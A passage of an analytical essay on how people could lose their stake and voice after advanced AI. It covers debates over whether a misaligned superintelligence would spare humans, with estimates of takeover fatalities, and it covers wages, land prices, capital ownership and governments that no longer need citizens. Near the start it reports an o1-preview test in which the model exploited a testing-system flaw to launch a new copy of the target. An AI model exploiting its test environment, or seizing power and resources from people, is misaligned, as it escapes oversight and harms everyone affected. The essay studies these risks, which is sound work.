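An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts and leave the rest alone. Yudkowsky doubts this because a company whose AI went off to run on a single solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of text. The target computer had failed to start, so the model used a flaw in the testing system to launch a new copy of it and made the copy output the text. The episode shows that training on hard problems can make a system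 very persistent, but an AI can be persistent without having an insatiable goal, and this task was complete once the model retrieved the text.

Yudkowsky's other reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that training might give an AI a hundred different goals, and one that can never be satisfied could come to dominate the rest. The small term for plain output did this when a machine divided land. An easygoing AI might also build a less easygoing one to do its work.

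### How little concern would be enough

Several people who take these dangers seriously still think a superintelligence might well spare people. Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, accepted in a reply that indifference could be fatal. But he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, so even a very weak preference about whether people lived or died would determine whether the AI killed them.

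A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as protecting obscure species and honoring gods they doubt exist. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences would probably be messy, as human preferences are, and that there are many ways a messy mind could end up caring slightly about the civilization that created it.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend have seized nearly all power. He argues that keeping people alive would then slow the growth of the AIs' industry, probably by less than a month, and that in the long run they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could reach. The fraction is so small because the AIs could eventually use billions of galaxies, and the expansion of space puts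 them out of reach only slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about one part in five billion of what is now reachable becomes unreachable each year, so a month's delay would lose the AIs about one part in 60 billion.

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them because someone else did. For example, it might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want because they expect the other to reason the same way. He thinks an AI is about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or from trades like these. One commenter on the notes put the chance at no more than 10 to 15%, and nobody has data that could settle the disagreement.

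The most direct reply is that slight concern is as hard to create as full concern. In a question session for the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky compared it to a computer that usually runs an old operating system but occasionally runs Windows 11, which someone still has to write in full. The comparison works if an AI must understand accurately what people need before its concern can help them. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people evolved, and that those details would probably be different for a very different mind.

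But the comparison holds only if concern for people has to be programmed in full, as software is. Today's models learn from human writing, which is full of the idea that killing people is wrong, and companies train them further to be considerate. A rough version of that idea might survive even if the training failed in other ways. It could stop an AI from killing people without covering everything they value, but it would have to last as the AI became far more intelligent and reconsidered its goals. Soares expects that the AI would often end up caring about something resembling people, and that it could satisfy that concern better by building replacements for them.

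Slight concern may also be too weak to protect people when the AI considers how much it could gain in total. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, even a billionth of them is 20 galaxies. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large the total. He thinks most people wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy.

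The disagreement depends on how quickly extra galaxies lose their value for the AI. People's share of land depended on a similar decline in value when a single machine divided land between people and output. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the AI spares what people live on only if the value it places on doing so (Δ) exceeds what it would gain by taking it. Nobody can yet measure either quantity for a future system.

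### Nearness and delay

People also live on some of the resources that would be most convenient for a superintelligence to use. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. Yudkowsky told Bankless that an AI could start spreading through space slightly earlier if it first consumed the energy readily available on Earth's surface. Christiano thinks the more likely danger is that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate as a side effect, long before anyone enclosed the Sun.

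Only a patient AI would lose little from a short delay. If an AI valued the future 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about one part in 1,200 of that value by waiting a month, which is more than 800,000 times Greenblatt's figure of one billionth. Very slight concern for people wouldn't be enough to make it accept that loss. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to seize power and more reason to make a deal with people.

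An AI system could lose even more by delaying if it is competing with other AI systems. Suppose two systems of equal size can each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people's habitat, it ends up half the size of the other and may lose everything in a war. Even if both preferred to spare people, they might not do it unless they could agree to slow down together. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

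Soares argues that an AI might also have reason to act quickly because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replies that a very powerful AI could make itself safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker AI might not be able to, so people could be in most danger from one that was only just strong enough to take over.

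Even people who think sparing is likely see a substantial risk of mass death. Greenblatt, who calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, there is a 25% chance that everyone dies, and that on average about half of all people die. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at around 50% if there is a takeover. Both estimates include people killed during the takeover itself, when an AI's slight concern for people would do little to protect them.

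### Survival, a reserve and a voice

An AI could spare people in very different ways. Redwood Research distinguishes between keeping people alive in a shelter, preserving the Earth's environment, and scanning people's brains and running the scans as software. An AI that aimed only to avoid killing anyone might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. A reserve on an intact Earth would give them a real stake, but only as long as the AI chose to maintain it.

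| What people keep | Cost to the AI, as a share of what it could eventually use |
|---|---|
| Scanned minds running as software | About a trillionth, perhaps less |
| Living bodies in a shelter | More than the scans, less than an intact Earth |
| An intact Earth | Probably less than a billionth |
| A veto over the AI's plans | As much as the plans they veto are worth |

The first three rows follow Greenblatt's guesses. The last row has no such estimate, because how much the AI would lose depends on how people use their power. If they could stop it from enclosing the Sun or settling other galaxies, it could lose nearly everything it wanted. An AI that cared slightly about people might give up a billionth of its resources for them. But it would have to care enormously about their wishes to give them that kind of power, so people would need some other way to get a voice.

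People could live well without a stake or a voice in how land and computing are allocated. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after cars replaced them, and that many of those left survive because people enjoy having them around. Some of these horses have good pasture and excellent veterinary care, but their owners decide how many to breed and when to sell the field.

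## What markets would leave to people

If a superintelligence and the companies running it respected property rights and paid for everything they used, people would keep what they owned and could buy what they could afford. Their stake in land and computing would then depend on how their income compared with prices.

### What work would pay

Most people live on wages. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo asks what would happen to wages once computers could do all valuable work. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do all this work with computers. Even with AGI, computers wouldn't necessarily do everything, because each job would use compute that could be doing something else. For physical jobs, he counts the energy that the machines use as part of compute. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council for the AI company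 Anthropic.

He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, growing food and moving goods. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing while the number of workers stays the same. If only people drove trucks, drivers would become scarcer relative to the goods waiting for delivery as computers produced more, and their pay would rise until it was worth using some compute to drive. The same would happen at every other bottleneck, so computers would eventually do at least some of the work at each one. People might still do some supplementary work on their own, but only if their wages were low enough that the compute was more useful elsewhere.

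Before AGI, compute and labor make each other more valuable, as trucks and drivers do, but afterwards their contributions just add up. If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches A(Q + H), where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A is the output per unit of compute. A worker whose job would take two units of compute earns 2A, however large the economy becomes. People who do supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would replace them.

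The table sets A and H to 1, so that total wages are always 1.

| Compute, as a multiple of what would replace all human work | Total output | Total wages | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |

Workers in the United States now receive about 60% of national income. Even the first row may be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. By these estimates, 8 billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers, and computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. But an AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job. If so, workers' share would fall much sooner.

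### Whether wages would rise or fall

Workers could receive almost none of the economy's income and still earn more than they do now. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce as much there as 1% of workers did before AGI. If markets already arrange work to maximize output, the move can't increase total output, so those workers must have been contributing at least as much in the AGI economy. In a competitive market, their wages would match that contribution.

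The argument concerns total wages, so some workers could still lose badly. Restrepo finds that if AI's abilities improve suddenly while compute is plentiful, the pay for a skill drops abruptly when AI masters the last task that needed it. He also compares the world after AGI with one that has no compute at all, whereas today's workers already use computers. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider it much less certain that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

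Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modeled how automation affects wages. Automation pushes workers into the tasks that remain, which lowers wages, while the economy accumulates more machines and buildings for people to work with, which raises them. In their baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow at first but collapse shortly before full automation, because people who do the last few things machines can't do are extremely valuable until machines learn to do those too. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also describes their aggressive scenario, in which full automation is only five years away. If a burst of automation stops short of replacing everyone, investment eventually catches up, labor becomes scarce again, and wages recover, rising along with output.

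Korinek and Suh think wages could keep growing even after full automation became possible, if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a Jewish ceremony in which the family of a firstborn son pays five silver coins to a member of the priestly class. Benzell thought no machine could earn that money, but Fradkin could easily imagine a virtual priest collecting it. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human in more important matters, such as treating a sick child, if an AI doctor were far better.

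Nostalgic jobs would also need customers with money. If priests, judges and athletes sold their services mainly to one another, they would bring in little money from outside the group but would still have to buy food from whoever owned the land. To keep up with rising land prices, they would need to sell to the people or machines that were getting rich.

### A doctor and an engineer

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Smith (2024) is more hopeful about wages. He bases his argument on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each producer does what it is best at relative to the other things it could do. A person can be worse than an AI at everything and still have a comparative advantage in something.

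In Smith's example, one unit of compute can do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering, while a human doctor does $200 worth of medical work in an hour. Together they produce $1,000 if the AI sees the patients and the doctor stays at home, but $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patients. The doctor therefore has work even though the AI is five times better at her job.

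In the same example, replacing an hour of her work takes a fifth of a unit of compute, which would otherwise produce $400 worth of engineering. Patients might therefore pay her up to $400 an hour before the AI became cheaper. In Restrepo's model, too, people earn at most the value of the compute they save.

If AI improved until a thousandth of a unit could do an hour of her work, the limit on her wage would fall to $2 an hour. She could still find work at that wage, but she couldn't live on it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues more generally that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level.

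Some people object that AI will become too cheap. Smith replies that abundant AI would make society much richer, people would want to do more with it, and the value of its best uses would keep rising. If a unit of compute came to produce $2 million worth of engineering, the doctor could again earn up to $2,000 an hour. But in Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed level as compute becomes plentiful, so wages stop growing. Smith's optimism about wages is justified only if the best uses of AI gain value faster than AI becomes able to replace people cheaply. Steve Newman argues more broadly, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, that Smith's reasoning relies on simplifying assumptions that would fail in an economy so different from today's.

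### When machines can outbid people for food

Comparative advantage helps people if AI is limited by something they don't need, such as the capacity of chip factories. But Smith himself says it may not help them if the owners of AI can turn energy and land into more compute, because people need energy and land too.

Suppose the doctor earns $400 an hour, or $3,200 for an eight-hour day, and spends $100 of it on the land and energy that provide her family's food, heating and home. Then an AI company finds a way to use the same land and energy to produce $5,000 worth of computing a day. It can offer far more than she can, and if supply doesn't grow, the price will rise until she can't afford to live. This would happen even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine and nobody has stolen anything from her.

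Markets have moved necessities away from poor people before. Smith mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which growing cash crops is thought to have worsened. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the Bengal famine of 1943 happened though food was not much scarcer than in earlier years. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, and rural laborers' wages hadn't kept up. Historians dispute his harvest figures, but most accept that the laborers were outbid.

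Smith doubts that this will happen with AI. He expects most governments to step in before people starve, and he notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of compute. That is good evidence about factories that people design and build, but a superintelligence might find a much easier way to make chips, and then land and energy would be the main limits. When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger was that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy", and he supported some kind of limit on data centers.

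Restrepo's argument for higher wages has the same gap, because people in a zone without AGI would have to compete with everyone outside for the land and energy they need. Benzell objects that a very powerful AI might take wood before people could use it, though he still puts the chance that average wages will be higher a century after AGI at about 70%. Fradkin puts it at about 80%. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo's results hold only if AI finds substitutes for scarce materials, space and energy as well as for labor.

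Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, which is more plausible for energy than for land. He also shows that even if the supply didn't grow, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. A farmer who owns her field, for example, can always go on farming it as before, so she will rent it out only if she gets more for it than she makes by farming.

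But a tenant doesn't have that choice. Suppose workers earned 60 in total before AGI and landowners 5, and that afterwards workers earn 20 and landowners 100. Their combined income rises from 65 to 120, as Restrepo's result requires. Someone who lives on wages has lost two thirds of her income, and the land she rents costs 20 times as much.

### What land costs now

AI's owners can already outbid farmers for land. The US Department of Agriculture put the average rent for cropland at $160 an acre a year in 2024. In a Purdue University survey that year, more than half of the farmers who had discussed leasing land for a solar farm said they were offered at least $1,000 an acre. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield found that large plots for data centers sold for an average of about $244,000 an acre, equivalent to a rent of about $12,000 a year at a 5% return.

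| Use of an acre in the United States | Approximate yearly cost of the land | Multiple of cropland rent |
|---|---|---|
| Crops | $160 | 1 |
| Solar farm | $1,000 or more | 6 or more |
| Data center | $12,000 | 75 |

Developers pay so much because they want particular plots with a grid connection. They need very few of them, so these figures don't mean that most farmland is about to become more expensive. A wheat farmer a hundred miles from the nearest substation will probably never get an offer. Rents would rise everywhere only if computing needed so much land that developers had to bid for ordinary fields.

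Solar farm revenue suggests how high land rents could then go. At 10 watts per square meter, an acre of solar farm yields about 355 megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $14,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour, while an acre of corn brings in around $750. Most of the solar revenue now pays for panels, equipment and financing. If robots made panels almost free, and demand for computing kept electricity prices where they are, nearly all of the $14,000 could go to the landowner.

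That acre of corn contains enough calories for about 20 people for a year. At today's rent, each person's share of the land costs $8 a year. At $14,000 an acre, it would cost $700. An American with a steady income could pay this, though meat would become very expensive because livestock eat so much grain. But according to the World Bank, around 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. Land for an all-corn diet would take nearly two thirds of their income or more, before they had paid anyone to grow, store or deliver the food.

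Better technology could weaken this effect. Food grown indoors or made by microbes might need much less land, and a superintelligence would probably be good at developing these methods. But they would still need energy, and people would compete with computers for that too.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate that natural resources now receive about 5% of the world's income, with few signs of an increase. For the price of the median American house, a buyer can get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel expect the share to stay low, possibly for a long time, but to approach 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

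### When losing influence becomes losing necessities

The prices of land and energy largely determine whether relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, turns into absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. If incomes rise tenfold while food prices triple, people can buy over three times as much food as before, however rich the owners of AI become. But they can buy less than a third as much if incomes triple while food prices rise tenfold.

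Markets could cause absolute disempowerment only if AI put land and energy to uses worth more than people could pay, and its demand outgrew the supply. People's total income, including any from property or the government, would also have to rise more slowly than the price of what they need. If any of these conditions failed, people might still eat well even if they lost nearly all their influence.

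Official statistics could easily hide the change. Kulveit and colleagues note that entertainment in virtual worlds and drugs that produce pleasant moods might become abundant while necessities became unaffordable. An average that included both could show living costs falling, even though cheap entertainment can't replace food. They also worry that companies would stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on because serving AI was more profitable. In a mild example from December 2025, the chipmaker Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply more to its larger customers as AI data centers drove up demand. Consumers could still buy memory from other companies, but they would be in serious trouble if fertilizer companies stopped supplying the farms that feed them.

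The change could also come quickly. Computing would take most of the land only in its last few doublings, so land could remain cheap until then. People might have had decades of rising incomes and affordable food, which would give them little reason to prepare.

### Living on property instead of wages

People could get by without wages if they owned enough of whatever became valuable, but many own very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% have no shares in companies, even through a fund.

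| Households, by wealth | Percentage of publicly traded shares owned by households |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

A few large technology companies own most of the computers that run advanced AI, so most people can own compute only through shares. Even that is becoming harder, because ordinary investors usually can't buy shares in private companies, which now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

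Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but Trammell and Patel don't expect it to gain much from automation. Most of a typical home's value comes from the building and from being near other people, and a robot factory needs neither. Owning a home does protect people from rising rents, which could matter more to them than the home's price, but a small garden won't grow enough food to live on.

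Farmland is even more concentrated. Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini (2021) estimated in *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?* that the largest 1% of the world's farms operate more than 70% of its farmland. But hundreds of millions of small farmers have their own land to live on, which might protect them better than shares would if food became scarce. People who have neither land nor shares, and whose work is worth less than the food they need, would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

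Trammell and Patel think inequality would keep growing after full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich pull further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. Someone with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so each additional hammer earned its owner less and made workers more valuable. If robots could swing the hammers, wealth could keep accumulating without raising wages.

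Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose three families start with the same wealth, live entirely on their investments and earn 20% a year. One saves 90% of its income, another saves half, and the last spends everything. After 50 years, the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second and nearly 4,000 times as rich as the third. The third family still has as much money as it began with, but if land prices rose in proportion to the richest family's wealth, it could afford to buy or rent only a tiny fraction of the land it could at the start.

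Brian Albrecht objects in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income could rise a lot without reaching 100%. For capital to grow forever, investors must always earn enough to make saving worthwhile and to replace equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, every additional machine has to bring in 33% of its price each year, no matter how many there already are. Capital would stop growing if the return fell below that, perhaps because land ran short, and workers might keep 20 or 30% of all income.

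Albrecht's objection is a good reason not to treat a labor share of zero as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about land. If a shortage of land is what stops capital from growing, landowners can charge a great deal for it, and workers have to pay those higher rents out of their remaining share. Albrecht doesn't model this, since his analysis divides income only between labor and capital.

Other critics think Trammell and Patel are too optimistic about human owners. According to a commenter on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that rapid technological change would keep creating new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would know far more than people about which ones to buy. People couldn't protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because the most valuable new assets might never reach a public market. The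 commenter expects humanity's share of capital to fall to roughly zero. This forecast assumes that AI systems can own property or control it in practice. If they only manage it for human owners, their better judgment would make those owners richer, and existing wealth would give people a much stronger stake.

### Buying power as a voice

Money gives people a voice as well as a stake, because companies produce what customers will pay for. When enough people want to buy coffee, for example, farmers plant it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so ordinary people have a large effect on how land and factories are used, without having to attend a hearing or organize a campaign.

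This voice depends on people's share of all spending, so it can shrink while they get richer. Suppose ordinary people have 60 of the economy's 100 units of income and the owners of AI have 40. Everyone spends a tenth of their income on land, so ordinary people get 60% of the land. AI then makes the economy a hundred times larger. Ordinary people's income doubles to 120, while the owners' income rises to 9,880. If everyone still spends a tenth on land, ordinary people get only 1.2% of it. They can buy twice as many manufactured goods, assuming those prices haven't changed, but only a fiftieth as much land. Even if they spent their entire income on land while the owners still spent a tenth, they would get less than 11% of it.

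The loss would be smaller if the owners of AI had little interest in land. But if they spent their money to meet capability requirements, they would want land for solar farms and data centers.

Boycotts would also lose force. A power company that earns most of its revenue from households has to worry about angry customers. If households provided only 1% of its revenue, it could lose all of them and make up the difference with a small price increase for data centers. Shareholders have a more direct vote, but fund managers usually cast it for people who invest through funds. A family could therefore own part of a data center company, live comfortably on the dividends and have no practical way to stop the company from buying the farms that supply their food.

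## Whether governments would still answer to people

People priced out of food and land by the demand for computing could still turn to their governments. In a democracy, voters elect legislators, who can tax the owners of data centers, pay everyone an income or forbid building on farmland. This would protect people only if governments kept doing what voters wanted once votes were all they still needed from the public.

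### What stands behind a vote

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because governments can't function without them. Workers and shoppers pay most taxes. Soldiers and police carry out orders, but sometimes refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Civil servants can delay an order they think is illegal, tell a journalist about it or resign.

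AI could remove all of these needs. A government could live on taxes from the companies that owned the machines. It could use drones to clear a square and AI systems to issue permits, without relying on officers or clerks who might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to constrain officials less. Today, an official who ignores voters risks losing revenue and the cooperation of the police as well as the next election. Elections also depend on people to make the losers leave office and the agencies obey the winners.

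If labor's share of income fell, governments could raise a smaller share of national income by taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, calculate the maximum share as s/(1 + εs), where s is labor's share of income and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, a government can raise up to 46% of national income when workers receive 60% of it, but only 9.5% when they receive 10%, and about 1% when they receive 1%. In the last case, a government that spends a third of national income would have to get nearly all of its money from somebody other than workers.

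Laws might also become harder for people to understand. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. The politicians would still vote, but they might be unable to check what they were voting for.

### Clearing a valley by majority vote

Suppose a state about the size of Kentucky, with five million people, is deciding whether to let a company clear a farming valley for a two-gigawatt AI campus and 200 square kilometers of solar farms to power it. The valley's 10,000 residents each pay $8,000 a year in state taxes, or $80 million in total. The campus would pay $60 million. Approving the project would cost the state money, and the governor would need deputies to evict families they might know.

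Now suppose AI has replaced most work. The residents pay only $1,000 each, or $10 million in total, and the campus would pay $610 million. Approving it would bring the state an extra $600 million a year, enough to give everyone $120. Most people in the state now live on public payments, so voting to save the valley would cut their own income. The residents still have their 10,000 votes, but the rest of the state outvotes them.

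The company then asks for the next valley. If the state consisted of 500 such valleys, each vote would offer the majority another $120 a year for displacing 10,000 people. If all 500 passed, everyone would have an income of $60,000 a year and nobody would have anywhere in the state to live. Voters who looked ahead might refuse the first offer or cap the total by law, but no single vote would seem to decide the outcome.

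Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic, cultural and political losses could also reinforce one another. The company could spend part of its profits on campaigns for faster permits, which would let it build more and earn more. AI systems might write most of the news and keep many residents company, and people could gradually come to think it wasteful to farm valleys. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to their paper, accepts an important part of this argument. Cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, because a society whose ideas failed to do so would have collapsed. Once machines did the work, a society could adopt ideas that were terrible for people and still prosper.

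### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people provide a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organization's hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated adults pay more tax. If AI did the work instead, the government would get a better return from building power stations. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", economists' explanation for why some countries rich in oil or minerals have poor, badly governed populations.

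Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives a government some reason to educate its people for the future, and oil states still need human soldiers and clerks. They add that parents may well continue to prefer human teachers, but a government that gained nothing from educated citizens might stop funding the schools those teachers need.

This argument is about what governments would have reason to do, and governments don't always follow their incentives. Oil states provide some evidence, because many already get most of their money without taxing work much.

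### Governments that live on oil

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. He proposed that this was because governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, pay for strong security forces, and grow rich without the educated, specialized workforce that tends to demand a say. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that since about 1980, oil producers in the developing world had been roughly 50% more likely than other developing countries to have authoritarian governments.

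Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed in 2011 that relying on oil and other resources makes countries less democratic. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show that oil made their politics different, because the countries also differed before anyone found oil. A badly governed country may also depend on oil because few other industries can survive there. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country's politics before and after it came to rely on resources, tracing some countries back to 1800. They found no general tendency toward dictatorship, and in some tests more resource income went with more democracy.

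Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalyzed the same data in 2014 and found that oil did harm democracy, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalized the industry, mostly in the 1970s. If that explanation is right, oil harms democracy when rulers collect the money from it, and having oil in the ground does little by itself. The economist Kevin Tsui studied oil discoveries, which depend partly on geology and luck. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score nearly 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years.

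There is stronger evidence that oil helps dictators survive than that it destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand largely did not. Venezuela is a reason not to rely too much on this finding, since it had held competitive elections for four decades before its democracy broke down.

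Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil in 1969, and by 2025 it had saved more than $300,000 per citizen. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the government still needs people who work and pay taxes. Botswana, which was very poor at independence in 1966, has held regular elections ever since while relying heavily on diamonds. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years, and the party left peacefully. Diamond sales had slumped by then, so the government had less money to win voters over.

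Resource wealth has also had very different effects on how people live. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Oman's sultan took power during a rebellion and had good reason to win over the population. Equatorial Guinea's rulers faced no such threat and could keep the money for a small circle.

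Drago and Laine doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect people from the intelligence curse. A ruler who shares wealth to prevent a revolt can stop when the danger passes, and AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that danger permanently.

Qatar may be the closest existing case to a country that doesn't need its citizens' work. More than nine in ten of its workers are foreigners. Qatari citizens have a generous stake, including free health care, free schooling and often a government job, but they have very little voice and no power to replace their ruler. The foreign workers have neither a stake nor a voice, although the country would stop without them. Doing work that a country needs therefore doesn't guarantee people a voice, though citizens whose work isn't needed don't always end up poor.

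None of these countries had machines that could replace its army and civil service, so the evidence can't show how bad the intelligence curse would be. It does suggest that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. A strong democracy that set its rules before AI revenue became important would have a much better chance of staying answerable to its people than one that waited.

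### Whether voters could act in time

Voters could use their power while they still had it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Local votes against data centers in 2026 show that people will use this power against a rich industry.

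Retirees' influence also suggests that voters don't need to work to sway a government. Most Americans over 65 have stopped working, yet the federal government spends about a fifth of its budget on Social Security, mostly for retirees, and politicians are afraid to cut it. However, tens of millions of workers pay for the program and expect to use it themselves. If everyone were in effect retired, the money would have to come from AI companies, which wouldn't expect to receive benefits later.

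Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. People who feel threatened organize, and their resistance can slow a technology or change its direction. He expects some groups to defend AI because their incomes depend on it and others to fight it because they have lost their jobs. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may organize better than displaced workers did in the past. He thinks people are unlikely to slide smoothly into powerlessness without even attempting a revolt.

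His historical examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will win. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of troops, and the machines stayed. In the Swing Riots of 1830, farm workers destroyed threshing machines. But this time, the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found, places near the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote in 1832. The rioters frightened landowners who still needed people to harvest their crops and soldiers to keep order, whereas a later government might not need human workers or soldiers.

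Elections may also do little about economic power. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that modern democracies were designed to combine equal votes with great inequality of wealth, and quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi's remark that "American voters were powerless against owners." The remark is too strong, because local voters have beaten the owners of some of the world's richest companies by refusing building permits. But a town has no comparable way to redirect those companies' profits or decide what their computers do.

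Competition between countries could discourage governments from acting early. If one country taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens, its rivals might build faster and become stronger. Drago and Laine illustrate this with ancient warfare. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could afford weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread out again. Armies of machines could reverse that change, and a country that kept spending on people for their own sake might fall behind.

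Jedlička replies that countries will not all follow the same path. The European Union has strong traditions of labor protection and social security, and China's government tightly controls its companies. He considers a worldwide, permanent loss of power less likely than a mixture of outcomes. A mixture is plausible for the next few decades, and it would let people in one country learn from mistakes elsewhere. It would help less if the countries that protected people fell behind the others.

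### Whether the owners would stay in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, arguing that the convincing versions of the story either assume that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend or end with a few humans holding power over the rest. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners remain in charge, and governments have long experience of taxing and regulating rich people. A government can compel AI companies to pay taxes, so it doesn't have to rely on their generosity.

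David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered in an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, with historical examples of people who lost control despite owning property or holding office. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had the best political connections, but other people captured most of the new wealth. English kings once had enormous power but became figureheads.

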